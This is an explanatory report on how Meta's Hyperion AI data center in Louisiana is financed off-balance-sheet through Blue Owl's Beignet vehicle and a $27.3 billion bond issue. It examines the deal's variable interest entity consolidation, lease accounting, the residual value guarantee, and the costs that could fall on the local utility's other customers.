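# Off-balance-sheet financing of AI data centers: Blue Owl Capital, Meta and the Beignet vehicle

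## How the Hyperion deal is built and who pays whom

Hyperion is a data center campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, in rural northeast Louisiana, to train and run artificial intelligence systems. The buildings, with their power, cooling and network infrastructure, will cost about $27 billion, and Meta will be the only tenant. Most of the money comes from $27.3 billion of bonds that investors bought in October 2025. The bonds appear as debt on another entity's books, not Meta's, and the dispute over the deal starts with how that is possible when Meta has the whole campus to itself.

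### Why borrow through another company

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a given day. Lenders, shareholders and credit rating agencies use it to judge how much more the company can safely borrow, partly by looking at leverage, which is debt measured against earnings or the owners' stake. A company can avoid borrowing to buy a building by renting it instead. The landlord keeps the property, and the tenant records a liability only for the rent it has committed to pay. A company can also leave the borrowing to a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for one transaction that holds an asset or borrows money separately from the firms behind it. Hyperion uses both a lease and SPVs. This keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet only if Meta does not control the SPVs in the accounting sense, because a company must include in its own accounts whatever it controls.

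In the month of the Hyperion deal, Meta also sold $30 billion of ordinary bonds, which roughly doubled its debt, according to Matt Wirz's *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street* (Wall Street Journal, November 2025). It could borrow directly, but it did the other half of that month's borrowing through a separate structure, partly to protect its credit rating. *Meta, Blue Owl seal $30 bn private capital deal*, by the Bloomberg reporters Arroyo and Benitez, presented the financing as a model for other hyperscalers (companies that run computing facilities on the largest scale) that want to build without hurting their ratings. The Bloomberg columnist Shuli Ren reported in *Big tech's creative financing is fooling no one* that Meta approached the rating agencies Moody's and S&P before closing to make sure the structure would not hurt its own rating.

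On a mid-2025 earnings call quoted in Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books*, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said outside financing could support large projects and leave Meta room to change course if its needs changed. Bisnow also reports a harsher explanation from the investor Paul Kedrosky, that companies use such vehicles because they do not want rating agencies to look at their spending. Ren's report that Meta showed the agencies the structure in advance counts against a literal reading of Kedrosky's claim, but it supports a milder one, that the effect on ratings mattered a good deal to Meta. Flexibility and ratings are also hard to separate as motives here, because a short lease gives Meta both a way out and a small recorded liability.

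### The chain of ownership

Meta owns 20% of the joint venture that develops and owns the campus. Meta also manages the construction, will manage the property, and will rent the entire campus. The other 80% belongs to funds that Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm known for lending outside the public markets, manages for its clients. The funds hold their stake through Beignet Investor LLC, which issued the bonds.

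Reporters and lawyers have disagreed about what Beignet is. Wirz called it the joint venture itself, and others followed, including Susan Miller (2026) in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, filed with Louisiana's utility regulator for two advocacy groups. The Journal later described Beignet as a holding company that owns Blue Owl's portion of the venture, in a February 2026 article excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*. Ren also describes it as holding a majority interest in the venture.

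The parties' own advisers support the second description. Clifford Chance, the law firm that acted for Pimco, the largest bond buyer, said that Blue Owl's funds made the $27.3 billion offering to raise capital to invest in the venture (ABL Advisor, *Clifford Chance Advises PIMCO Funds on Investment*, 2025). Blue Owl's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, likewise treat the bonds as a source of the capital that Blue Owl's funds raised (*Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta*). S&P Global Ratings, which rated the bonds, wrote that Beignet borrowed to finance "its partnership with Meta" (*Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*), which means Beignet is a partner in the venture and not the venture itself. Beignet is the holding company, and the debt sits one level above the venture.

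Laidley LLC, the property company at the bottom of the chain, predates the deal. According to Miller's filing, it dates from March 2024, when it was a Meta subsidiary. Laidley alone signed the contract for the utility Entergy Louisiana to supply the campus with electricity. Miller, citing S&P, now names Beignet as Laidley's parent. The interpretation that fits the other evidence is that Beignet owns Laidley indirectly, through the venture.

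| Entity | Owner | Part in the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Owl funds | Blue Owl's clients | Put equity into Beignet |
| Beignet | Blue Owl funds | Owes the $27.3 billion of bonds; holds 80% of the venture |
| The venture | Beignet 80%, Meta 20% | Develops and owns the campus |
| Laidley | Most likely the venture | Property company; party to the electricity contract |
| Meta | Its shareholders | 20% owner, builder, manager, tenant and guarantor |

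This matters for the accounting argument, which is mostly about the venture. If Meta had to consolidate the venture, it would put the campus on its balance sheet and report Beignet's 80% as a stake held by outside owners. It would not automatically have to report the bonds as its own debt. That would require a further reason, such as a finding that Meta also controls Beignet.

Beignet was formed in Delaware on August 20, 2025, the same day Louisiana regulators approved three gas plants to serve the campus. Miller argues that Meta's guarantee of the electricity contract now comes from a company with "no connection" to the customer. That goes too far, because Meta still owns a fifth of the venture and will occupy the whole site. But her complaint that the regulators approved the plants on a different understanding of who owned Laidley is fair.

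### The money at closing

Meta (2025) announced three transfers on October 21, 2025. Blue Owl's funds paid about $7 billion in cash into the venture. Meta put in land and half-finished construction. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion.

Although the project still needed most of its money, the $3 billion payment to Meta appears to have been a refund of what it had spent beyond its 20% share. If the 80/20 split held from the first day and $7 billion bought 80%, the whole venture was worth $8.75 billion and Meta's share was worth $1.75 billion. After the payment to Meta, $4 billion of the cash stayed in the venture, so the land and construction work Meta had already paid for would account for the other $4.75 billion, which is $3 billion more than its share. These figures are rounded, and Wirz puts the spending that Meta left in the venture lower, at $1.3 billion.

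The two sides have committed to fund the total development cost in proportion to their stakes. On a $27 billion budget, Blue Owl's side would contribute about $21.6 billion and Meta $5.4 billion.

Blue Owl's own clients appear to have supplied between $2.5 billion and $3 billion of this money. Wirz reported an equity investment of about $3 billion, and Arroyo and Benitez, writing as the deal closed, reported about $2.5 billion. The gap is small enough to be rounding or a late change in terms. Meta's figure of $7 billion, the largest in circulation, is higher because it counts all the cash that reached the venture from Blue Owl's side. According to Meta's announcement, debt funded part of what Blue Owl raised.

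The $27.3 billion of bonds does not quite pay for the whole campus, although it nearly matches the $27 billion budget. Bonds and equity together gave Blue Owl's side about $30 billion, some $8 billion more than its share of that budget. Interest probably explains most of the difference. Meta's rent begins only in 2029, and until then the bondholders' interest most likely comes out of the money they lent. At 6.58%, that interest is about $1.8 billion a year, or roughly $6.5 billion by the middle of 2029.

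Once Meta's rent starts, it will pay the bondholders, provide a return to Blue Owl, and cover the campus's running costs, including electricity. This is S&P's account, as summarized by Catherine Kunkel, an energy consultant whose testimony accompanies Miller's filing.

### The bonds

Morgan Stanley arranged the financing and had asset managers compete for it. In July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *How Pimco Outmaneuvered Apollo, KKR to Win $29 Billion Meta Deal* (2025), the bank told the four finalists that they would have to pair up. Pimco and Blue Owl won, with Pimco as the main lender and Blue Owl as the owner.

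Beignet sold the bonds in October in a private offering to large institutional investors, without the public registration that an ordinary bond sale requires. The bonds pay 6.58% a year and mature in 2049. They amortize fully, so Beignet repays the principal in instalments and has no large sum to refinance at the end. Pimco bought about $18 billion, or two thirds. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, Sharon Goldman reported in *Meta's $27 billion bet* (Fortune, 2025).

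Meta could have borrowed more cheaply in its own name. GlobalCapital's *Bond Deals of the Year* lists the bonds Meta sold two weeks later, which pay 5.5% if they mature in 2045 and 5.625% if they mature in 2055. The Beignet bonds pay about 1.1 percentage points more, which adds close to $300 million in the first full year. Meta can expect to bear most of that because its rent services the bonds. The investment blogger findvalue23, in *Study*, puts the extra cost at about $6.5 billion over 24 years. That is too high, because it applies the premium to the full $27 billion until 2049 and ignores the instalments that reduce the debt. However, the instalments also shorten the bonds' effective term, and the premium is wider when measured against Meta's ten-year bonds, which pay only 4.875%.

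Beignet sold its bonds at face value, and within a week they traded above 110 cents on the dollar, according to The Real Deal's *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta's data center debt* (2025). Pimco had a paper profit of about $2 billion and had already sold more than $1 billion of its holding. If Beignet repays the principal through level payments from 2029 on, a price of 110 corresponds to a yield of about 5.6%, almost exactly what Meta paid on its own long bonds that month, so buyers in the open market were pricing Beignet's debt much as they priced Meta's. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) criticizes Meta for paying more than its own credit required, and adds that Meta does not seem constrained by leverage in the way that usually leads a company to use such a structure.

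Those prices date from a good month for AI debt. By July 2026 investors had become more nervous, and a different loan that Pimco had invested in, for an Oracle data center, had slipped to around 95 cents on the dollar (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below its AA- for Meta. No other agency rated them, which is unusual for a sale of this size, so the high grade rests on one opinion. S&P used its method for project finance, where lenders look to the income of one project for repayment. But the project has only one customer, so the rating depends on Meta. Meta's first lease term lasts only four years, while the bonds run for twenty after the campus opens. To cover the gap, Meta guarantees a payment, up to a limit, if it leaves and the campus has lost too much value. Kunkel quotes S&P's judgment that the guarantee "would be sufficient in most plausible cases to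 pay the remaining debt". The main risk S&P identified is that Hyperion stops mattering to Meta's AI plans and Meta leaves before 2049.

findvalue23, working from S&P material, adds two protections for the construction period: Meta owes full rent from June 2029 even if the buildings are late, with credits later, and it covers cost overruns beyond 105% of the budget. A blog is a thin source for contract terms of this weight. If they are right, bondholders carry very little of the risk that usually worries lenders to a half-built project. Lenders certainly valued Meta's backing. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits the guarantee with setting off a bidding war.

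### What Blue Owl gains and risks

Blue Owl's funds own 80% of Hyperion for an outlay of perhaps $3 billion. While Meta stays, the funds collect their side's remaining income after Beignet pays its bondholders. If Meta stays for the full twenty years, the funds will own 80% of a campus with no bond debt. Alexey Teplukhin, a managing director at Blue Owl, described the aim to Wirz as "a fixed-income risk with an equity-like return".

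Equity makes up no more than a tenth of what Blue Owl's side raised, and equity holders are paid after the bondholders in any sale. Ordinarily, a modest fall in the value of the campus would wipe out their investment. Here, by Wirz's account, Meta's guarantee covers the bonds and also Blue Owl's investment with a modest profit. The funds still carry some risk because the guarantee is capped and lasts only for the first 16 years of operation, while the last bonds fall due four years later. The funds could lose their money if Meta abandons the campus late, or when its price is far below what anyone planned for.

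In Meta's announcement, Blue Owl's chief executives, Doug Ostrover and Marc Lipschultz, say the firm can supply very large amounts of capital and has long experience with hyperscalers. Li, for Meta, says the deal combines its skill in building data centers with Blue Owl's in infrastructure investment. These statements explain why Meta might choose Blue Owl as a partner, though most of the capital came from Pimco and the other bond buyers. They do not explain why Beignet should hold the debt. Sean McDevitt, a consultant whose firm advised Meta on the deal, comes closer to explaining that. He told Fortune that outside capital frees a company from the limits of its own cash flow, and compared the arrangement to a mortgage that lets a family buy a bigger house. But a family counts its mortgage among its own debts, which makes the comparison awkward for the deal's defenders.

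Blue Owl has also financed data centers through more conventional loans. With the developer Stack Infrastructure, it arranged a loan for an Oracle campus in New Mexico that Proximo, a project-finance publication, calls the largest bank project financing ever for a data center. Two other Oracle projects, in Texas and Wisconsin, show the effect of a long lease. According to Wirz, Oracle leased these sites from the developer Vantage for 15 years, and more than 30 banks lent $38 billion for five years. The loan should fall due while Oracle still owes many years of rent, so the banks can rely on the lease when they judge whether a new lender will take over the debt. Hyperion's bondholders have a stronger tenant but a much shorter lease. Meta's first term ends in 2033, and for the remaining 16 years the bondholders depend on Meta renewing, on its guarantee, or on what someone else will pay for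 the campus.

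## Who controls the venture under the accounting rules

A company that holds most of the votes in another entity normally consolidates it, adding the entity's assets and liabilities to its own accounts. Meta would not consolidate the venture under that test, because Blue Owl's side owns 80% of it and controls its board. But votes are a poor guide to control when contracts fix in advance most of what an entity will do. US accounting rules have a separate category for such cases, the variable interest entity (VIE). Meta accepts that the venture is a VIE, so its minority stake does not determine whether the campus belongs on its balance sheet.

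### The two-part test

A VIE's primary beneficiary must consolidate it. In *Beyond the hype*, a joint article from two accounting newsletters, deepquarry and McKenna quote the test from a guide by Ernst & Young (EY), which is also Meta's auditor. The primary beneficiary has the power to direct the activities that most significantly affect the VIE's economic performance, and it has an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the VIE. A company that meets only one of these conditions does not consolidate. The test is qualitative, and deepquarry and McKenna stress that no bright line separates the VIEs a company must consolidate from those it may leave out.

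Meta's exposure is very hard to dispute. Losses are judged against the size of the VIE, so a loss that Meta could easily afford still counts if it would be large for the venture. Besides its 20% stake and its share of the construction costs, Meta could lose money on its guarantee, which has a threshold of about $28 billion, slightly more than the campus will cost to build. Meta puts its maximum exposure at $46 billion. It does not argue that any of this is insignificant, but says it does not consolidate the venture because it lacks power over it.

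Blue Owl's funds have significant exposure too, so exposure does not determine which side controls the venture. At most one party can be the primary beneficiary. If two unrelated parties share power and neither can act without the other, neither consolidates the venture.

### Meta's remarketing argument

Meta sets out its reasoning in Note 5 of its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period to March 2026. It starts from the venture's purpose and design, and considers what could change the value of the campus or the venture's ability to generate cash. It concludes that the decisions that matter most are those about "remarketing" the campus, including negotiations with future tenants and sales of individual properties. Meta states that it does not have power over the activities that matter most, and so is not the primary beneficiary. In the same paragraph, it discloses that it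 provides construction management, administrative and property management services to the venture.

Jonathan Weil attacked this conclusion in the Wall Street Journal on November 24, 2025. He called the absence of both the campus and the debt from Meta's balance sheet "too good to be true, and it probably is", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta's Accounting of Its Louisiana Data Centre 'Strains Credibility'*. According to the summary in Wallstreetcn's *"Implicit Guarantee" but "Not Consolidated"!* (2025), Weil granted that Blue Owl controls the board but pointed out that legal form does not decide the question. He argued that Meta knows how to run data centers, while Blue Owl is a financier. Meta also manages the construction, bears the risk of overruns and delays, and provided the guarantee. In a February 2026 article excerpted by Slashdot, Weil again argued that the venture's economic success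 will ultimately depend on Meta's decisions and know-how.

When Meta announced the deal, it cited its 15 years of experience with data centers, which supports the factual part of this argument. Some of Weil's points are about exposure, which Meta does not contest. The overruns and the guarantee show that Meta could lose a lot of money, but the test also requires power. Expertise counts as power only if it comes with the right to make decisions. Meta's contracts to manage the construction and the property give it decisions to make, so they are better evidence for Weil's side.

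The best reply is that these decisions may have little effect on the venture's returns, because the venture is a landlord. Once the lease starts, Meta owes the rent however well or badly it runs the campus, and its payments also cover the running costs. If Meta manages the cooling poorly, its own computing suffers but the rent stays the same. Whether Meta trains good AI models in the buildings affects the venture only if it influences whether Meta stays.

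The size of the lease supports this reply. Meta has committed to about $12.3 billion of rent for the first four years, or roughly $3.1 billion a year. At that rate, the venture would collect about $61 billion over the full twenty years, four fifths of it after the first term, when Meta is free to leave. If Meta left, the venture would have to find another tenant or a buyer for a huge campus in rural Louisiana, and the terms it got might change its returns by tens of billions of dollars.

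Construction is a harder case for Meta, because there is no rent before 2029 and the manager's decisions affect what the campus costs and when it opens. A 10% overrun would be $2.7 billion, which is still much less than what is at stake if the only tenant leaves. If Meta bears most of the overruns, as Weil says, they would cost the venture's other owner little.

### Who decides whether remarketing happens

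Meta can reasonably argue that remarketing matters more than day-to-day management. But remarketing happens only if Meta decides to leave. Until then, Blue Owl's side has no empty buildings to offer, and Meta's renewal options let it keep the campus for twenty years. Meta's decision every four years about whether to stay is arguably the one that most affects the venture.

Meta describes the deal in much the same way, writing in Note 5 that the venture provides "strategic optionality and flexibility" as its needs change. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), an analyst asked Susan Li how investors should think about the off-balance-sheet obligations in its data center ventures. Li answered that the ventures let Meta reconsider its computing needs every four years, and that the value of its backstop falls over time. Neither point is about who has power over the venture.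 If anything, the first supports the critics' case, because the analysis of power begins with a VIE's purpose and design, and a main purpose of this one is to give Meta a choice.

Meta's defenders could respond that every tenant with a renewal option can choose whether to stay. An office tenant may ruin its landlord by leaving, but that doesn't mean the tenant was running the landlord's business. The tenant is exercising a right under its contract, and the landlord then has to find a new tenant for its property. On this view, remarketing is the important activity because Meta might leave.

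That answer would be sound if Meta were an ordinary tenant, but Meta is also part owner, builder, manager and guarantor. Under the US consolidation standard, when a company's economic interest is disproportionately greater than its stated power, the size of that interest may indicate that the company has more power than the contracts show. This provision is not decisive by itself, but it is a reason to look closely at Meta, which has a 20% stake and has given a guarantee larger than the construction budget.

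The guarantee also weakens the claim that remarketing matters most. If Meta leaves and the guarantee's conditions are met, Meta makes up the shortfall between the value of the campus and the threshold. For losses the guarantee covers, a bad sale costs Meta money and leaves the venture about where it was. The argument that fixed rent makes operating decisions unimportant to the venture would then also apply to many remarketing decisions. Meta can answer that, under US rules, rent from an operating lease generally counts as part of the landlord's own returns, while a residual value guarantee can count as an outside interest that absorbs the landlord's losses. On that reading, swings in the campus's value are part of the venture's performance even if Meta ends up paying for them. Meta says it took expected payments under the guarantee into account, but it does not show how they affected the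 result.

In the November article, Weil also questioned whether anyone else could use a campus built to Meta's specifications, according to deepquarry and McKenna. If nobody could, the right to look for new tenants would be worth little. Current demand suggests otherwise. On the July call, Li said Meta had received offers for computing capacity at multiples of what it had paid. But those offers were for working capacity in a very tight market, and Blue Owl's side could not start re-letting an empty Hyperion until 2033.

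The remaining premise is that Meta does not make the remarketing decisions. Blue Owl's control of the board makes this plausible, but Meta does not state in Note 5 who makes them, or whether it can veto a sale or a new tenant. A veto might not give Meta control, since no party consolidates the venture if power is shared, but it would make the arrangement less simple than Meta's wording suggests. Meta's conclusion looks defensible under the rules, but a careful accountant could reach a different one.

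### What EY's critical audit matter means

EY accepted Meta's decision not to consolidate the venture. Its opinion on Meta's 2025 accounts was unqualified, meaning that it found them fairly presented under US rules. It also reported the decision as a critical audit matter. Auditors must do this when they have communicated a matter to the board's audit committee, the matter relates to material accounts or disclosures, and it involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment. In the text that deepquarry and McKenna reproduce, EY says the difficulty lay in identifying the activities that most affect the venture's performance and in assessing whether Meta has the power to direct them. The critics dispute Meta's position on both points.

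Weil called this a "red flag" and wrote in the February article that auditors rarely issue such a warning about a specific, high-profile transaction at a major client. IFR told investors to read a critical audit matter as a sign of a "borderline call". It also asked how much influence a flagship client has over the people who review its accounts, but offered no evidence that Meta had pressured EY.

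deepquarry and McKenna reject the inference. Nothing in the auditing standard connects a critical audit matter with questionable accounting, and most of them concern areas that are simply complicated, such as uncertain tax positions. EY never called Meta's treatment aggressive. They are careful to add that EY did not call it conservative either, and they take no position of their own on whether Meta should consolidate.

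McKenna and deepquarry are right about what the label means. A judgment can be difficult to audit without being close, and "borderline" is IFR's word. But they agree with Weil that this matter deserves investors' attention, because it was new that year and concerned an unusual transaction. They counted only a handful of S&P 500 companies with more critical audit matters than the year before, though some companies had yet to file when they made the count in mid-February. The notice is good evidence that the accounting result depends on a judgment about who has power over the venture, but weak evidence about whether Meta judged correctly.

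IFR also doubted that other companies could copy the structure, since a different auditor might reject the same conclusion. Meta has continued to make similar deals, but these don't show whether companies with other auditors could do the same. In July 2026, it announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop and own a data center campus in El Paso, Texas (Meta, 2026).

### The response from regulators

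The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces accounting rules for listed companies, has addressed the issue in general terms. At an accounting conference in December 2025, Ella Karafiat of its Office of the Chief Accountant said that data center arrangements often involve several parties and may raise VIE questions. Karafiat said companies need to evaluate power and economics carefully over the life of the entity and consider whether a tenant's involvement in construction raises lease accounting issues. The entity's whole life matters for Hyperion because Meta's role is largest during construction and Blue Owl's would be largest after Meta left. deepquarry and McKenna suggest that the SEC may have made the remarks because it is monitoring these deals or because a company consulted it confidentially about one.

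On July 30, 2026, William Edick, a securities lawyer, filed a freedom of information request for any SEC correspondence about the accounting for Meta's venture with Blue Owl, including letters in which Meta might have sought approval in advance. Jenkins, in *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta*, reports that Edick did not identify a client or explain the request. The request is not evidence that such letters exist. Neither the SEC nor the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the US accounting rules, appears to have ruled publicly on Meta's conclusion.

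### What consolidation would change

The bonds are Beignet's debt, so whether consolidation would put them on Meta's balance sheet depends on which entities Meta would have to consolidate. Commentators usually assume that it would, and deepquarry and McKenna write that it would add billions of dollars of debt. Meta had $58.7 billion of long-term debt in March 2026, and the $27.3 billion of bonds would raise that by almost half.

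| | Campus | Bonds | Meta's lease | Outside owners' stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consolidation (current treatment) | Off Meta's balance sheet, apart from its 20% investment | Off | Liability from 2029 | None reported |
| Venture only | On | Off | Cancels out | Beignet's 80% of the venture |
| Venture and Beignet | On | On | Cancels out | Blue Owl funds' equity in Beignet |

If Meta consolidated only the venture, the finished campus would add about $27 billion to Meta's assets, but the lease would disappear from its accounts because a company cannot owe rent to itself. Meta would therefore report more assets and, from 2029, possibly fewer liabilities than it would without consolidation, the treatment its critics object to. This assumes that the venture has no large debts of its own and that no contract requires Meta to treat Beignet's stake as a liability.

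Meta could arguably be the primary beneficiary of Beignet as well, which would put Beignet's bonds on Meta's balance sheet. Beignet's income comes from the venture, so whatever most affects the venture also affects Beignet, and Meta's rent and guarantee support the bonds. But Blue Owl appears to make Beignet's own decisions, such as how to vote its 80% stake in the venture and whether to sell it. A finding that Meta controls the venture would strengthen the case for consolidating Beignet but would not prove it.

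The published descriptions of the deal do not make clear which result would follow. IFR applies Meta's statement about the venture to Beignet, as if the two were one entity. The owners' commitment to fund the project in proportion to their stakes is consistent with the venture getting its money from them rather than borrowing it from bondholders. Even so, Beignet could have lent the venture some of the bond money, in which case consolidating the venture would put a debt to Beignet on Meta's balance sheet. The venture's own balance sheet would show any such loan.

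## The four-year lease and the guarantee behind it

As long as Meta does not consolidate the venture, the main Hyperion liability on its balance sheet will be the rent it owes. The size of that liability depends on whether Meta has to count rent only for the four-year term that starts in 2029, for which it has committed about $12.31 billion, or also for some of the renewals that could keep it on the campus for 20 years.

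Large technology companies rarely lease a data center for less than ten years, according to Bisnow. A residual value guarantee (RVG) makes up for the short term of Meta's four-year lease. It is a promise to pay if the property is worth less than a set amount when Meta leaves. That amount, the RVG threshold, starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over the guarantee's 16 years.

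### When the lease reaches the balance sheet

Under ASC 842, the US lease standard, a tenant records a lease liability when the landlord makes the property available. Before that, the commitment appears only in the notes to the accounts. In March 2026, Meta had about $28 billion of operating lease liabilities on its balance sheet and disclosed another $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun. The $182.9 billion presumably includes Hyperion. Tenants that control a building during construction are an exception, the issue Karafiat of the SEC raised.

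When the leases begin, Meta will record the present value of the rent for the lease term, which includes the four years it cannot avoid and any renewals it is "reasonably certain" to exercise. That is a high threshold, though the accounting standard sets no percentage. Meta will have to weigh its economic reasons for staying, such as the importance of the campus to its business, the cost of moving, and how the rent compares with market rates.

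The table shows how much depends on this judgment. It assumes a flat rent of $3.08 billion a year, paid annually, and a 5% discount rate. Meta has not disclosed the rent for later terms, so the figures beyond four years are only illustrative.

| Years counted | Total rent | Liability at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $12.3 billion | $10.9 billion |
| 8 | $24.6 billion | $19.9 billion |
| 20 | $61.5 billion | $38.4 billion |

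Counting every renewal would add about $27 billion to Meta's liabilities, roughly the amount of the bonds.

The four-year term keeps Meta's recorded lease liability low. Wallstreetcn credits the small liability to operating lease accounting, which treats the lease as rental rather than a financed purchase, but that is only partly right. Since 2019, large US companies have had to put both operating and finance leases on the balance sheet, and they measure the liability the same way for both. A finance lease looks more like borrowing because the tenant reports interest and depreciation instead of a level rental expense, and analysts are more likely to count the liability as debt.

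### What the guarantee could cost

If Meta ends a lease or does not renew it, and certain other conditions are met, the most it owes under the guarantee is

payment = max(0, RVG threshold − fair value).

Suppose the threshold has fallen to $24 billion by 2033 and Meta leaves the whole campus. If the campus is then worth $30 billion, Meta pays nothing. If it is worth $18 billion, Meta pays the $6 billion difference. Even an empty campus could be worth something, so Wallstreetcn overstates the guarantee when it says Meta would cover everything owed to the bondholders if no new tenant appeared.

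Under the guarantee described in Meta's note, each property's value is compared with its own threshold, which could raise the cost to Meta. If two buildings had thresholds of $3 billion each and were worth $4 billion and $1 billion, they would together fall $1 billion short, but Meta would pay $2 billion because the surplus on one would not offset the shortfall on the other. Bisnow reports plans for at least nine buildings. Separate leases may also let Meta give up some buildings and keep the rest, although Meta does not say whether it can.

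The guarantee accounts for most of Meta's maximum exposure to loss, the figure a company must disclose for the most it could lose through a VIE it does not consolidate. For March 2026 that figure was $45.99 billion:

| Component | Amount |
|---|---|
| Meta's investment in the venture | $2.37 billion |
| Rent for the first term | $12.31 billion |
| RVG threshold | About $28 billion |
| Future funding commitments (the remainder) | About $3.3 billion |

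The remainder is close to what the budget implies: Meta's share is $5.4 billion, and subtracting its existing investment leaves about $3 billion.

Meta is very unlikely to lose $46 billion. The campus would have to be worthless while the threshold was still at its starting level, and even then Meta would get four years of use for its rent. But the figure leaves out any rent Meta would owe after renewing.

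### Why these are operating leases

Under ASC 842, a tenant counts a guarantee differently when measuring its lease liability than when classifying the lease. The liability includes only what the tenant will probably owe under the guarantee. Meta says payments under its guarantee are "not probable" and has recorded no liability for them. To classify the lease, the tenant must count the full amount it has guaranteed, however unlikely payment is. The lease is a finance lease if the present value of the rent and the guaranteed amount comes to substantially all of the property's fair value. The standard accepts 90% as a reasonable cutoff.

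The published figures make it hard to see how Hyperion passes this test. If the campus is worth the $27 billion it costs to build, the cutoff is $24.3 billion. First-term rent has a present value of $10.9 billion, again at a 5% discount rate. The remaining $13.4 billion is equivalent to a guarantee threshold of about $16 billion in 2033. But if Beignet repays its bonds in level installments from 2029, it will still owe about $24 billion then, and a $16 billion threshold would leave a third of the debt uncovered. A $24 billion threshold would bring the total present value to about $31 billion, well over the cutoff.

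There are several possible explanations. The threshold may fall faster than the debt, or the undisclosed conditions may reduce the amount that counts as guaranteed. The finished campus may also be worth more than it cost. A $24 billion threshold would just about fit a value of $34 billion, which is plausible because data centers with a power supply were scarce in 2026.

Meta called the contracts "operating lease agreements" when it announced the deal, but a tenant formally classifies a lease when it begins, so the formal classification is still to come. The notes to Meta's March 2026 accounts do not show the calculation. They also do not address another test, under which a lease is a finance lease if the property is so specialized that the landlord would have no other use for it afterward. Weil's doubts about whether anyone else could use the campus are therefore also relevant to the lease's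 classification.

Failing either test would not bring Beignet's bonds onto Meta's balance sheet. Meta would still record a liability of about $10.9 billion for a four-year term, but it would look more like debt.

### Whether Meta's judgments contradict each other

Weil argues, according to Wallstreetcn's summary, that if Meta may well leave, it should record a liability for what it may have to pay under the guarantee. If the guarantee instead makes leaving so expensive that Meta will stay, Weil argues, Meta should count the renewals in the lease term, which would make its lease liability much larger.

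The judgments that renewal is not reasonably certain and that a guarantee payment is not probable can both be right, because Meta pays only if it leaves and the campus is worth less than the threshold. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Meta renews in 2033 and a 40% chance that it leaves. If half of all departures would lead to a payment, the chance of a payment is 20%, and both judgments hold.

It may be more realistic to assume that most departures would lead to a payment. Miller argues that Meta would most likely leave because demand for AI had weakened, which would also lower the value of the campus. But even if 90% of departures led to a payment, a 40% chance of leaving would mean only a 36% chance of a payment. If accountants treat 80% as reasonably certain and 70% as probable, both of Meta's judgments hold whenever the chance of leaving is between 20% and 70%, even if every departure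 leads to a payment.

Meta's accounting is therefore not logically contradictory, but it can leave out a large expected cost. If there is a 36% chance of a payment and the average payment is $10 billion, the expected cost is $3.6 billion. Meta would record none of it, because the rule depends on whether payment is probable, regardless of its size.

A better objection is that the chance of leaving may be well below 20%. Meta is designing the campus for its own use and keeps increasing its investment there. *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the latest increase in July. Entergy has announced a further agreement with Meta and expects savings for its other customers over 20 years. According to Miller's motion, Entergy told regulators before the Blue Owl deal that the customer could "reasonably be expected to continue operating the Project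 for the foreseeable future". If Meta is that unlikely to leave, its judgment about the guarantee is safe, but its four-year lease term is hard to defend.

It is also reasonable to doubt that Meta will keep renewing. Nobody knows what kind of computing it will need in 2033, and by then it may have to replace many of the machines it installs in 2029 anyway, which would make moving cheaper. If Meta had an 85% chance of renewing at each of the four dates, it would have only a 52% chance of staying for all 20 years. Under an 80% standard, only the first renewal would count, giving an eight-year term and a liability of about $20 billion. That seems more plausible than four years or 20, though Meta does not have to make the formal judgment until the leases begin.

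Under IFRS 16, the international lease standard, a tenant with this combination of renewal option and guarantee must treat renewal as reasonably certain if the landlord gets substantially the same return whether or not the tenant renews. Meta reports under US rules, but the test is still a useful check. The bondholders' return might be much the same whether or not Meta renews, but Blue Owl's funds would do much better if Meta stayed, so the venture's return as a whole probably depends on renewal.

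Meta's likely renewal also raises some doubt about its claim that remarketing is the activity that matters most to the venture. If Meta is almost certain to stay, the venture may never have to look for another tenant. But an activity can matter most even if it is unlikely to happen. The US consolidation rules give the example of a pool of commercial mortgages in which the most important activity is managing loans that default, even though investors expect most borrowers to pay. The example only partly supports Meta's claim, because the manager of those loans does not decide whether the borrowers default, while Meta decides whether remarketing begins.

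### How much flexibility Meta gets

Meta presents the short lease as a way to stay flexible, and in its announcement it describes the guarantee as a cost-efficient way to balance the option to leave.

This arrangement gives Meta more flexibility than an ordinary long lease. If Meta had signed for 15 years at the same rent and wanted to leave after four, it would still owe about $34 billion, less whatever it could earn by subletting. Under the actual deal, it would owe nothing more if the campus had held its value, and at most the threshold if the campus had become worthless.

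The short lease has much less of an advantage over owning the campus than over a long lease. If demand for AI collapsed and the campus was worth only $10 billion in 2033, an owner would bear the loss in value. With a threshold of $24 billion, Meta would have to pay $14 billion to leave, so the guarantee would remove much of the lease's protection when Meta would most want to use it. If Meta's plans changed while other companies still wanted the space, it could pay little to leave, but an owner could also sell at a good price. Flexibility explains why Meta preferred a short lease to a long one, but it is a weaker explanation for leasing the campus instead of owning it.

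### Who pays for the power plants

Meta's right to leave in 2033 worries some of the other customers of Entergy Louisiana, the utility that supplies Hyperion. Entergy originally estimated the cost of the campus's three gas plants at $3.2 billion. It will spread that cost over 30 years, but Laidley's electricity contract lasts 15 years and Meta's first lease term lasts four. In January 2026, Miller's clients, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked the state's utility regulator to investigate whether households and businesses would have to pay for the plants if Meta left early. They also doubted that Meta's guarantee still held now that Meta was no longer Laidley's parent.

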